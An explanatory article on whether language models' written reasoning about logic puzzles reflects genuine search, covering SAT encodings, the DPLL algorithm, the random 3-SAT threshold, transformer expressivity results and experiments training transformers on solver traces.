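# Do language models search when they reason step by step through logic puzzles?

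## Logic puzzles, systematic search and written reasoning

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using everything written so far as input for the next token. When a user gives such a model a logic puzzle, the text before the answer often looks like somebody's working. It may contain a supposition (the Norwegian lives in the first house), a few consequences, a contradiction, a retraction and a new attempt with the second house. Computer programs have solved puzzles this way since the early 1960s, and computer scientists call this method search. The model's text may not be the record of a search, however, and the answer may not have come from one. Logic puzzles are good for investigating this because a short program can check the answer and, in many cases, each written step.

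### From puzzle to formula

Most of this research puts its puzzles in a standard form called the satisfiability problem (SAT), where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables). A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and a solution must make every clause true. The clause (¬a∨b) means "a is false or b is true", which is equivalent to "if a, then b". In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals or, in looser usage, at most three.

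*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turns 3-SAT formulas into puzzles about ordering food for a group. Each dish is a variable, and each guest's preferences are a clause. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, and is content if the order includes at least one of the liked dishes or leaves out the pie, which gives the clause (nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie).

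Grid puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses or pets, can be translated in the other direction, into logical clauses. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each own a different pet from a cat, a dog and a fish. Each possible pairing, such as "Ann owns the cat", gets its own variable. The rule that Ann owns something becomes (Ann-cat ∨ Ann-dog ∨ Ann-fish), and the rule that she doesn't own two pets becomes (¬Ann-cat ∨ ¬Ann-dog) and two more clauses like it. The clue "Ben does not own the cat" becomes the single-literal clause (¬Ben-cat).

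Sudoku can be encoded in the same way, on a larger scale. The encoding in *Effective problem solving using SAT solvers* (2019) has 9³ = 729 variables, one for each combination of row, column and digit. Each of the 81 cells must hold exactly one digit, and each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and box, which gives 4 × 81 = 324 "exactly one" rules. Each rule takes one nine-literal clause, requiring at least one of the nine variables to be true, and 36 two-literal clauses, each preventing two of them from both being true. The total is 324 × 37 = 11,988 clauses, the figure that *G-RRM* (2026), a paper on steering SAT solvers with neural networks, reports for a 9×9 grid. Each printed digit adds a one-literal clause, and the formula has a solution exactly when the Sudoku does. Clauses with more than three literals can be converted to 3-SAT with helper variables, as when z splits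 (p∨q∨r∨s) into (p∨q∨z) and (¬z∨r∨s).

### A search on six clauses

The classic search procedure for SAT is the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm (DPLL). It guesses a value for a variable, works out what that value forces, and undoes the guess if it reaches a contradiction. In *The Language of Search*, Huang and Darwiche (2011) treat DPLL as the prototype of systematic search and note that solvers descended from it routinely handle practical problems with several million variables.

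The solver draws the forced consequences by unit propagation, which means setting a literal to true because every other literal in its clause is already false. When the solver backtracks, it undoes the guess and everything it deduced from that guess, then tries the alternative.

Here is a formula small enough to follow by hand:

1. (¬a ∨ b)
2. (¬a ∨ c)
3. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
4. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)
5. (a ∨ b ∨ d)
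6. (a ∨ c ∨ ¬d)

If DPLL starts by guessing that a is true, the run goes like this:

| Move | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| a true | guess |
| b true | clause 1: ¬a is false, so only b is left |
| c true | clause 2: ¬a is false, so only c is left |
| d true | clause 3: ¬b and ¬c are false, so only d is left |
| contradiction | clause 4: all three literals are false |
| a false; b, c and d open again | backtracking |
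| b false | guess: no clause forces anything at this point |
| d true | clause 5: a and b are false, so only d is left |
| c true | clause 6: a and ¬d are false, so only c is left |

The solution is a = false, b = false, c = true, d = true. This table is a solver trace, a step-by-step record of a real search algorithm's run. Huang and Darwiche draw the same information as a tree, with a node for each variable chosen, a branch for each value tried, and a leaf wherever the search reaches a contradiction or a solution.

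In this run, the solver proved that a is false, because setting a to true led to a contradiction. It only guessed that b is false, and the guess worked. If it had guessed that b was true at that point, it would have found a second solution, with c and d both false.

Other valid steps, which DPLL doesn't take, can also lead to the answer. In *Explaining Necessary Truths*, Kardeş and DeDeo (2025) work through another puzzle with four variables and six clauses, two of which are (x₃∨¬x₄) and (x₃∨x₄). Whatever x₄ is, x₃ has to be true. This step is called resolution, and unit propagation cannot make it because neither clause has shrunk to one literal. Resolution also works on clauses 3 and 4 above, which together rule out b and c both being true. If a were true, b and c would both have to be true, so a is false, and the solver can deduce this without guessing.

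### The right answer by an illegal step

Suppose a person or a model narrates the solution like this: "Try a true. Then b and c are true, so d is true, and clause 4 fails. So a is false. Since a is false, clause 1 makes b false. Then clause 5 makes d true, and clause 6 makes c true."

The answer is correct and matches the one DPLL found, but the remark about clause 1 is a mistake. Clause 1 is (¬a∨b), which is already satisfied when a is false, whatever b is. The narrator has in effect turned "if a, then b" into "if not a, then not b". The second solution, in which b is true, proves that the clauses don't force b to be false. DPLL also set b to false, but as a legal guess rather than a deduction.

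The harm becomes clear if we add a seventh clause, (a∨b), which leaves only the solution with b true. DPLL reaches "a false" as before, and clause 7 then forces b to be true. The narrator also reaches "a false", but concludes from clause 1 that b is false and then finds that clause 7 fails. The narrator could take back a guess and try b true, but believes that b false is a deduction, so has nothing left to try and declares a solvable puzzle unsolvable.

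A single invalid step is weak evidence that whoever wrote it cannot search, because people who understand the search algorithm can make the same mistake. Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treated an already satisfied clause as if it forced a value. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) do the same in a worked example in the appendix of *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*. With x₁ false, they read (¬x₁∨x₃) as forcing x₃ to be true. That clause is already satisfied, and the formula's other two clauses, (x₁∨¬x₂) and (x₂∨¬x₃), force x₃ to be false. They clearly know how the algorithm works, since the same paper proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can run DPLL in text.

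### Why "no solution" is the harder claim

Checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the clauses to confirm that each contains at least one true literal. The check doesn't depend on how the assignment was found, so the flawed narration gets full marks if the examiner grades only the last line.

A claim that there is no solution can't be checked this way, because it is true only if every assignment fails. Four variables allow 16 assignments, and n variables allow $2^n$. A search can rule out many of them at once, as in the run above, where the contradiction under "a true" ruled out eight. Removing d from clause 5 and ¬d from clause 6 leaves (a∨b) and (a∨c). The puzzle then has no solution, and two short branches show this by excluding all 16 assignments. If a is true, the puzzle fails as before. If a is false, the shortened clauses force b and c to be true, clause 3 forces d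 to be true, and clause 4 fails again.

That argument proves nothing if either branch contains an illegal deduction, even if the puzzle really has no solution. A correct verdict of "no solution" is also poor evidence by itself that the solver went through the cases, because a random guess between the two possible verdicts is right half the time. An assignment that satisfies hundreds of clauses is much harder to find by luck, at least when there are few solutions.

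A search procedure is sound if every assignment it returns satisfies every clause and it reports "no solution" only when none exists. It is complete if it finds a solution whenever there is one and otherwise establishes that there is none. DPLL is both. A program that tries random assignments and reports the first one that satisfies every clause is sound but not complete, because it will run forever on an unsolvable puzzle. Someone who gives up after a few branches and declares the puzzle unsolvable is following a procedure that is neither sound nor complete. From here on, "systematic search" means exploration that rules out possibilities only for valid reasons and leaves none unexamined before declaring a puzzle unsolvable.

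In the worst case, DPLL's running time grows like $2^n$, and for decades many theorists suspected that no method could do fundamentally better. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, states it as the claim that the worst-case time to solve a SAT problem is exponential. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 by presenting a method, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. The proof checker Lean can verify the proof. OpenAI announced in the same month that one of its own models had independently refuted the hypothesis.

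Older papers that call 3-SAT exponentially hard in the worst case are out of date on this point, but OpenAI's algorithm does not change how puzzles are solved in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), found that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

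### Where random puzzles are hardest

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a typical puzzle is. Researchers who want many puzzles of controlled difficulty usually generate them at random. They choose three variables for each clause and negate each variable with probability one half. Difficulty then depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost every large formula has a solution when the ratio is below about 4.27, and almost none does when it is above. The running time of DPLL peaks at about the same ratio. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) describes this pattern as easy-hard-easy.

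The search tree explains why both regions are easy. Below the threshold, solutions are plentiful, and most guesses lead to one without much backtracking. Far above it, each guess sets off a long chain of unit propagations that soon hits a contradiction, so the branches are short and the solver can close them all quickly. Near 4.27 there are few solutions or none, but a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until the solver has made many more guesses, so the tree grows deep before the solver can rule out any of it. The number of nodes in the tree is a common measure of hardness, used for instance in *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions*.

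The peak is also partly an effect of averaging. According to *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026), solvable formulas get harder and rarer as the ratio rises, while unsolvable formulas get easier and more common. The average difficulty rises while solvable formulas dominate the average and falls once unsolvable ones do. This explains where the peak is, but it is less clear why formulas near the threshold should be hard regardless of the algorithm. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* still called that an open question.

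The number 4.27 is difficult to derive. A random clause with three literals excludes one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has $2^n(7/8)^m$ solutions on average. This average drops below one only when the ratio of clauses to variables exceeds about 5.19. Between 4.27 and 5.19, a typical formula has no solution, but a few rare formulas have so many that the average stays above one. The more exact value, 4.267, comes from calculations in statistical physics, and experiments agree with it. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k*, proved that such calculations give the right threshold when clauses are long enough, but their proof does not cover clauses with three literals. Carenini, in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (2026), still lists as a conjecture that the threshold settles at a fixed ratio for every clause length.

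The threshold matters for testing language models mainly because guessing from the number of clauses doesn't work near it. Away from 4.27, a model can do well without any search by answering "solvable" to formulas with few clauses and "unsolvable" to formulas with many. Close to 4.27, both answers are about equally likely, which is why Pan and colleagues kept their test formulas between 4.1 and 4.4. Small formulas near the threshold can still be easy, because the peak in difficulty describes how the work grows as formulas get larger. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 assignments at any ratio, and a computer can easily try them all, though doing so in prose would be tedious.

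### What it would mean for the text to reflect a search

The intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Early on, users elicited it with prompts that told the model to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that end in a good answer). Hazra and colleagues chose the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 partly because they could read its whole chain of thought, while the other leading reasoning models hid theirs or displayed it only on a website.

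The text a model writes feeds back into it as input, so the text can serve as working memory. A model can write "a is false" and use that line several hundred tokens later, though it doesn't necessarily do so. The claim that a chain of thought reflects a search combines three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

A trace is valid if every written step is a legal move of the search the text describes. A checker can test this without access to the model, but only after the rules of the search are fixed. Pan and colleagues accept any order of guesses and deductions as long as each token conforms to DPLL. Under that standard, the resolution argument about clauses 3 and 4 would count as an error, although it is logically sound.

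In practice, as in the invented narration above, valid steps and correct answers do not always occur together. Pan and colleagues trained small transformers on solver traces, and in one test condition 99.81% of the verdicts were right while 86.06% of the traces were legal throughout. In at least 13% of cases, then, the model reached the right verdict with an illegal step in its trace.

An answer depends causally on the written steps if changing those steps changes the answer in the way they imply. The six-clause puzzle is suited to testing this. An experimenter can stop the model just after it has established that a is false, insert "guess b true" as its next step, and let it continue. A model that works from the text should end with c and d false. If it still returns b false, c true and d true, the answer came from somewhere other than the text. Grading the answers would not detect this,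 because both assignments satisfy all six clauses.

A trace with no errors can still fail this test, because a model that saw the puzzle in training could recall the solution and write a correct DPLL run before stating it. The flawed narration could pass if the model actually used the line "b is false" to produce the later lines about c and d, even though that line was an illegal step.

A correlation between a model's written steps and its conclusion doesn't show that the steps led to the conclusion. Kardeş and DeDeo had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solve four-variable puzzles and then name the one variable that was the main reason for the solution. When the model had backtracked on a variable, it named that variable 36% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. The path through the puzzle may have shaped the explanation. But the model was also much more likely to name a variable that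 occurred in many clauses, and it might have chosen such a variable for both its first guess and its later explanation. Kardeş and DeDeo didn't edit the model's text, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Internal match concerns whether the computation inside the network corresponds to the steps in the text. In the first branch of the run, a, b, c and d become true in that order. A network could produce the same lines by going through the alphabet, writing "true" each time and giving the next clause number as the reason. Every step would be legal, and later steps might depend on these, but the network would not be doing unit propagation. Renaming the variables would expose this crude trick, but a subtler one might survive any rewording of the puzzle.

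Written reasoning could also be accurate without affecting the answer. A network could carry out the entire search in its layers before writing anything, and then report that search accurately. Editing the text would not change the answer, because the network would already have found it.

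## Proofs that a transformer can carry out search in text

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions and mixes in a weighted average of them. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The top layer's output at the last position determines the next token, which completes one pass. A bigger puzzle gives each layer more vectors to process but doesn't add layers, so a pass can perform the same number of operations in sequence whether the puzzle has five clauses or five thousand.

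DPLL can need a very long sequence of operations, since each deduction may depend on the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can do in one pass. Writing tokens gets around this limit because the network reads each token back on the next pass. A result from the last layer can then become input to the first, and a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes in a row.

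### The limits of a single pass

Theorists describe a pass as a circuit whose depth is the number of gates a signal must go through in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, everything it can compute in one pass is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. If the precision is fixed, everything the network can compute in one pass is in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

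Unit propagation is an example of what this excludes. DPLL never has to guess when every clause is a Horn clause, which has at most one literal without a negation. For example, (¬x∨¬y∨z) is a Horn clause that means "if x and y, then z". Unit propagation makes some variables true, and if it meets no contradiction, setting all the others to false completes the solution. But the chain of forced values can be as long as the puzzle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) list solving Horn formulas among the problems as hard as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in time polynomial in the input length. So a single pass can't finish unit propagation on every formula unless TC⁰ and P are the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026.

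He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply a list of elements from a 60-element group, where the order of the factors matters, and had them answer in one pass without writing any steps. Two-layer networks kept the running product correct for about 8 elements, four-layer networks for about 30, and eight-layer networks for about 110.

The limits are weak for small puzzles. A ten-variable formula near the threshold has about 43 clauses and 1,024 possible assignments. A shallow circuit could check all the assignments in parallel with about 45,000 gates: one for each clause under each assignment, one per assignment to combine the results, and a last one to output whether any assignment works. None of the theorems prevents a large language model from doing something similar in one pass. With 50 variables, a circuit of the same design would need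 more than 10¹⁷ gates.

### What written tokens add

Merrill and Sabharwal measured the gain by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard abstract computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. They proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. Together with the other results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, this gives the following picture:

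| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | everything a Turing machine does in n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | everything a Turing machine can compute |

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine by using its text in place of the tape. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote then. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a similar construction for circuits, in which the transformer writes one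 token for the output of each gate.

SAT is in P only if P = NP. So if P and NP differ, as most theorists expect, a transformer that solves every SAT puzzle must write a number of tokens that grows faster than any polynomial in the puzzle's size, at least on the hardest puzzles.

Some results don't depend on unproved conjectures. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable token budget r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, there are problems that a transformer can solve with about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens but that no transformer can solve with a number proportional to r(n). Transformers can therefore solve more problems with $n^{1.01}$ tokens than with n. The proof builds on a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so it doesn't show whether any familiar puzzle is among the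 new problems. Theorists know little about the minimum number of tokens for particular tasks. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites one of the few results, that parity, multiplication and finding a median all take at least a linear number of tokens when each attention operation can pick out only one position.

### A network built to run DPLL

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem already implies that some transformer can run DPLL in text, because a Turing machine can run DPLL. But the text would be a log of tape movements, which would be hard to recognise as work on a puzzle. Pan and colleagues wanted text that looks like a person's working, with one token for each deduction rather than each tape movement. They proved that for any maximum number of variables p and clauses c, some transformer can solve every 3-SAT formula within those limits by writing out a DPLL run. It has 7 layers with up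 to 5 attention heads (attention operations running side by side). Its number of parameters grows as p², and it writes at most $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ tokens.

The construction turns clauses and partial assignments into rows of 2p zeros and ones, with one place per literal. The six-clause puzzle has eight places, in the order a, b, c, d, ¬a, ¬b, ¬c, ¬d. Clause 1, (¬a∨b), becomes (0,1,0,0,1,0,0,0). The partial assignment that sets only a, to true, becomes (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0). A second row for the same assignment, (1,1,1,1,0,1,1,1), has a 1 for every literal that isn't false yet, here all except ¬a.

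The dot product of two rows (multiply them place by place and add up the results) counts the places where both have a 1. Write E(C) for a clause's row, E(A) for the row of true literals and N(A) for the row of literals that aren't false yet. The network then needs three tests:

- The assignment satisfies the formula if E(C)·E(A) is at least 1 for every clause, since each clause then contains a true literal.
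- There is a conflict if E(C)·N(A) is 0 for some clause, since all its literals are false.
- A clause with E(C)·N(A) = 1 has a single literal that could still make it true. If that literal's variable has no value yet, the clause forces it.

Here are the counts just after DPLL has guessed that a is true:

| Clause | True literals, E(C)·E(A) | Literals not yet false, E(C)·N(A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
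| 1. (¬a ∨ b) | 0 | 1 |
| 2. (¬a ∨ c) | 0 | 1 |
| 3. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) | 0 | 3 |
| 4. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) | 0 | 3 |
| 5. (a ∨ b ∨ d) | 1 | 3 |
| 6. (a ∨ c ∨ ¬d) | 1 | 3 |

The first column contains zeros, so the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula yet. The second has none, so there is no conflict. Clauses 1 and 2 have a count of 1, and they force b and c.

The same tests rule out the earlier illegal step. Once the search has established that a is false, clause 1 has two literals that aren't false, ¬a and b, so its count is 2 and it doesn't force a value for any variable.

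An attention head can find the smallest count in a single operation by comparing the assignment's row with every clause's row and putting its weight on the clause with the lowest count. For the first test, Pan and colleagues added a dummy entry with a fixed count of one half. If the head selects the dummy, every clause contains at least one true literal. To find forced literals, they set the dummy's count to one and a half, so that the head selects all the clauses with a count of 1. The head averages their rows, and a feed-forward network removes the literals whose variables already have values.

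Ordinary attention never puts all its weight on the highest-scoring entries, so the others introduce a small error. Larger network parameters reduce this error by making attention sharper. Pan and colleagues found that the verdicts on their hardest test sets were all correct once they raised the sharpness setting to 17.5, and that at lower settings the errors increased with the number of variables.

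### How the network picks the next token

The first four layers locate the clauses and the current assignment in the text and add up their literals to make the rows. The fifth layer runs the three tests. The last two layers and the output step apply a list of priorities, and the first rule that fits determines the next token:

1. If the assignment satisfies every clause, write "solvable".
2. If there is a conflict and the assignment contains no guess, write "unsolvable".
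3. If there is a conflict and the assignment does contain a guess, write "backtrack".
4. After a backtrack, copy the previous assignment up to its last guess, then write the opposite of that guess.
5. If some clause forces a literal, write it.
6. Otherwise, write a marker that announces a guess, followed by a literal whose variable has no value.

The second rule depends on a detail of the fourth. When the network reverses a guess, it writes the new value without the guess marker because it has in effect deduced that value. If an assignment has no markers, the search has therefore already ruled out every alternative. If that assignment leads to a conflict, nothing remains to try, and the network can correctly answer "unsolvable".

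On the six-clause puzzle, the network could write "guess a, b, c, d, backtrack, ¬a, guess ¬b, d, c, solvable". That is 12 tokens, counting each guess marker as one, and the theorem's limit for four variables is 128.

Pan and colleagues proved by induction that the text always follows a legal DPLL run, however the network chooses its guesses. They also wrote the construction as a program and compiled it into weights, without training. They built one network for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, with between 4 and 20 variables. It got every verdict right, including on the third of the sets that consisted of pairs in which changing a single literal made a solvable formula unsolvable.

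It also wrote far less than the theorem allows, because unit propagation cuts off most branches early. None of the test formulas took more than $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$ tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables, while the theorem's limit is almost 42 million. The lower limit is only a curve that Pan and colleagues fitted to their own random puzzles, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for larger formulas or for puzzles designed to be hard.

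### The work behind each token

The limit of $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ doesn't depend on the number of clauses, because the network checks all of them at once in each pass. A formula with 88 clauses requires 88 comparisons for every test, none of which appear in the text. In the run above, the token "b" follows "guess a" without any mention of clause 1, and the word "backtrack" doesn't identify the clause that failed.

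The network sometimes derives more in one pass than it writes. After "guess a", it derives both b and c, writes one, and derives the other again on the next pass. Once a, b and c are all true, clause 3 forces d and clause 4 forces ¬d, so the contradiction can already be detected. The network still writes either d or ¬d first, then "backtrack" as the next token.

Even a flawless trace from a network that runs DPLL is a summary of the network's computation. A reader can check each step against the clauses, but can't learn from the text how the network arrived at it. So when a language model's reasoning includes a correct deduction without a stated reason, the omission isn't evidence that the model guessed.

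The designer of a trace partly decides how much it leaves out. The training traces in *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) also record a DPLL search, but they include the simplified formulas as well as the partial assignments. For ten variables, their sequences run to 13,804 tokens. The curve for Pan and colleagues' network gives about 140 tokens for puzzles with the same number of variables and nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables.

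### When the search outgrows the memory

A transformer can only add to its text, so the record of every failed branch stays in the input until the end. In a long search, these records fill the model's context window, which is its maximum input length. DPLL itself only has to store the current branch and which alternatives are still open. This takes space proportional to the number of variables, even when the search takes exponentially many steps.

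PENCIL lets the model discard finished branches. The model writes an opening marker before it starts on a subproblem, then its working, a separator, the result and a closing marker. Once the closing marker appears, an ordinary program deletes the working and all three markers, leaving only the result. Branches can be nested, like function calls. In the six-clause puzzle, the program would reduce everything after "a true" to a note that this branch has no solution, and the model would go on to "a false" with almost none of its earlier working still in the text.

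With this rule, the longest sequence for a ten-variable SAT puzzle fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For Einstein's puzzle, in which five houses have five attributes each, it fell from 151,192 to 3,335. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on such records with a context window of 2,048 tokens. On ten-variable formulas, the networks that erased their finished branches gave the right verdict on all 100 test puzzles, while those that didn't erase were right on 50%, no better than chance. On Einstein's puzzle, the networks scored 97% with erasing and 25% without.

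Those gaps mostly reflect memory limits. Yang and colleagues cut off any sequence that didn't fit in the window, so the networks without erasing lost most of their records on the large puzzles. When they lifted the limit for a related logic problem with up to six variables, both kinds of network could in principle have reached perfect scores, and the ones that erased reached their best performance with less computation. The 97% score on Einstein's puzzle also seems less impressive given that only 78% of the steps in the working matched the solver's.

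Yang and colleagues also proved a general version. If a Turing machine needs T steps and S cells of tape, a transformer with an erasing rule can reproduce its output with a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. The transformer compresses its text to the essential information whenever the text grows to more than twice the length of that information. Erasing saves space but not time, so a search with a million steps still takes on the order of a million tokens. Yang and colleagues also argued from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that SAT requires exponentially long chains of thought without erasing. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so that argument no longer holds. The weaker claim that a polynomial length isn't enough still holds, since it assumes only P ≠ NP.

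### From possible weights to trained weights

Pan and colleagues' theorem refutes the objection that a system which predicts only the next token can't backtrack. Their compiled network does backtrack, and it reads the current assignment from the text at every step, so it would pass the earlier test of inserting "guess b" after the first backtrack. At least one transformer therefore writes valid traces, depends on them for its answers and computes internally what the text describes.

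But the theorem shows only that for each limit on puzzle size, there are weights that work. Pan and colleagues call this a non-uniform model of computation, meaning that larger puzzles may require a different network, whereas a language model uses the same weights for puzzles of every size. More importantly, nobody chose those weights to carry out DPLL. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them so that the model predicts its training text better or earns more reward. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show whether training finds them or settles on others that solve most puzzles by a different method.

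He and colleagues observed such a failure in one of their multiplication tasks. For a second group of 60 elements, a shallow circuit can compute the product of a list of any length, so a single pass is enough in theory. But the transformers they trained to answer without written steps didn't learn to do this, and got only a quarter of the products right at length 128.

Unlike proofs that a transformer can search, impossibility proofs cover every possible set of weights. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if no shallow circuit can exceed some accuracy on a task, then no transformer can exceed it in a fixed number of passes, however it was trained. This limit applies to commercial language models, but only on sufficiently long inputs. One has to examine a trained model to find out whether it searches. For that reason, Pan and colleagues treated learning as a separate question and investigated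 it by training ordinary transformers on DPLL traces.

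## Models trained on records of real search

Pan and colleagues trained standard transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, to read a formula and write out a DPLL run. A conventional solver generated the example runs in the notation used by the hand-built network. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, half of them solvable. There are more than 10⁵⁶ possible formulas with six variables, so the models couldn't do well on new formulas by memorizing the training examples.

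For some of the training sets, Pan and colleagues again used pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one solvable and the other not, to keep the models from guessing the verdict from surface statistics. Other sets contained ordinary random formulas, or "skewed" ones in which some variables and signs occur more often than others. Each kind covered two size ranges, 6 to 10 variables and 11 to 15.

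On new formulas of the same sizes, the models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time, whichever kind they had trained on and whichever kind they faced in the test. Pan and colleagues point out that transformers answering in a single pass had failed this sort of transfer in earlier work. The share of traces without a single illegal token was lower, from 86% to 99%. These are the shares for 11 to 15 variables:

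| Test formulas | Trained on pairs | Trained on random formulas | Trained on skewed formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 98.66% | 97.57% | 86.06% |
| Random | 98.56% | 97.99% | 91.70% |
| Skewed | 97.02% | 95.98% | 91.51% |

The standard is strict, since an error rate of one illegal token in 660 brings the share of flawless 100-token traces down to 86%. Surprisingly, the table's bottom row shows that models trained on pairs wrote cleaner traces for skewed formulas than models trained on skewed formulas did. Perhaps a model trained on skewed formulas can predict many tokens from frequencies alone, while a model trained on pairs has to check the clauses, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

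### Larger formulas than in training

Both verdicts and traces got much worse when formulas had more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar variable names can't be the reason, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the names so that all 20 appeared in training. Lack of space is also unlikely to be the reason. The models could handle 850 tokens, and a 20-variable formula takes up at most 352, which leaves enough room for the longest run the hand-built network needed for such a formula.

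Pan and colleagues consider the collapse consistent with their theorem, under which larger puzzles may need a larger network. But their compiled network handled 4 to 20 variables with a single set of weights. So a transformer can generalise over this range, though training on the smaller formulas didn't produce one that does.

Hyner, Dušek and colleagues, in *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, saw a milder decline with a more sophisticated solver that uses clause learning. After each contradiction, the solver identifies the assignments that caused it and adds a clause that forbids the combination. The researchers trained models with 9.5 million parameters on separate records of the solver's main loop, unit propagation and contradiction analysis, for formulas with 5 to 15 variables. An external memory stored the assignments and clauses, and inserted them into the text whenever the model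 generated a request for them.

Even with that help, accuracy fell on formulas with 16 to 25 variables. The model trained on all three procedures reproduced the solver's main loop exactly in 99.6% of cases at familiar sizes and 87.7% at larger ones. The figures were 96.9% and 65.0% for unit propagation, and 94.3% and 47.1% for the analysis of contradictions. Exact reproduction is a stricter test than legality, because a legal step counts as wrong if the solver didn't take it. Records for the larger formulas averaged 3,858 tokens, close to the model's limit of 4,096, so some of the decline may come from records that didn't fit.

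### Identical states, different decisions

A model can write legal steps but choose them for the wrong reasons. In DPLL, the decision to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search: the values assigned so far, the values still possible for the other variables and the alternatives already tried. How the solver reached that state doesn't matter. In the six-clause puzzle, a solver that has guessed "a true" may deduce b, c and d and find that clause 4 fails, or deduce c, b and ¬d and find that clause 3 fails. Either way, it backtracks to "a false" with all other variables unassigned, and nothing about the abandoned branch should affect its next step.

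Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models follow this principle in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* They trained transformers with about six million parameters on 5,000 solver records for solvable 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. Each record has one block per decision, which gives the current state and then the solver's action. The current state contains all the information needed to predict the action, but ordinary attention also lets the model use earlier blocks.

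For the same-state test, Phua and colleagues collected pairs of moments from different runs in which the current block was identical, token for token, but the history before it differed. They compared the model's most probable action at each moment. The actions matched in only 71% of 28,420 pairs, and in 89% of 458 pairs on a map-colouring task.

Some of that disagreement is harmless, because an action includes the choice of the next variable to guess, and DPLL permits any choice. Phua and colleagues therefore tested the decision to backtrack separately, using 1,314 states, of which 113 contained a contradiction that unit propagation had already exposed. Given a contradictory state and a sound one, both picked at random, the model should assign backtracking a higher probability in the contradictory one. It did so 94% of the time with the history in view and 77% of the time without it. The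 model failed to favour backtracking in 51% of the contradictory states with the history and in 99% without it.

Another control inserted three blocks from unrelated puzzles between the formula and the current state. Models with ordinary attention, trained on shortened records, almost always changed their choice of variable when these blocks were added. Their output therefore depended on the earlier text, but not in a way that supports a claim of search, because steps from another puzzle have no bearing on the right choice.

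### A mask over the past

As a remedy, Phua and colleagues propose an attention mask, a fixed rule about which positions can use information from which others. Under their mask, called Selective State Attention, the tokens of a decision block can use information from the formula and their own block but not from earlier blocks. Position numbers restart with each block, so they don't show how long the search has been running. The mask adds no parameters and leaves the training records unchanged.

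With the mask, the model chose the same action in all 28,420 pairs. This result follows from the design, since two identical blocks after the same formula must now produce identical outputs. More informative is how many of 200 test puzzles each model solved, with the full history in its input or with only the formula and the current state:

| Model | Full history | Current state only |
| --- | --- | --- |
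| Ordinary attention, trained on full records | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Selective State Attention, trained on full records | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0% |
| Small network without attention, given the state as a list of features | not tested | 99.2% |

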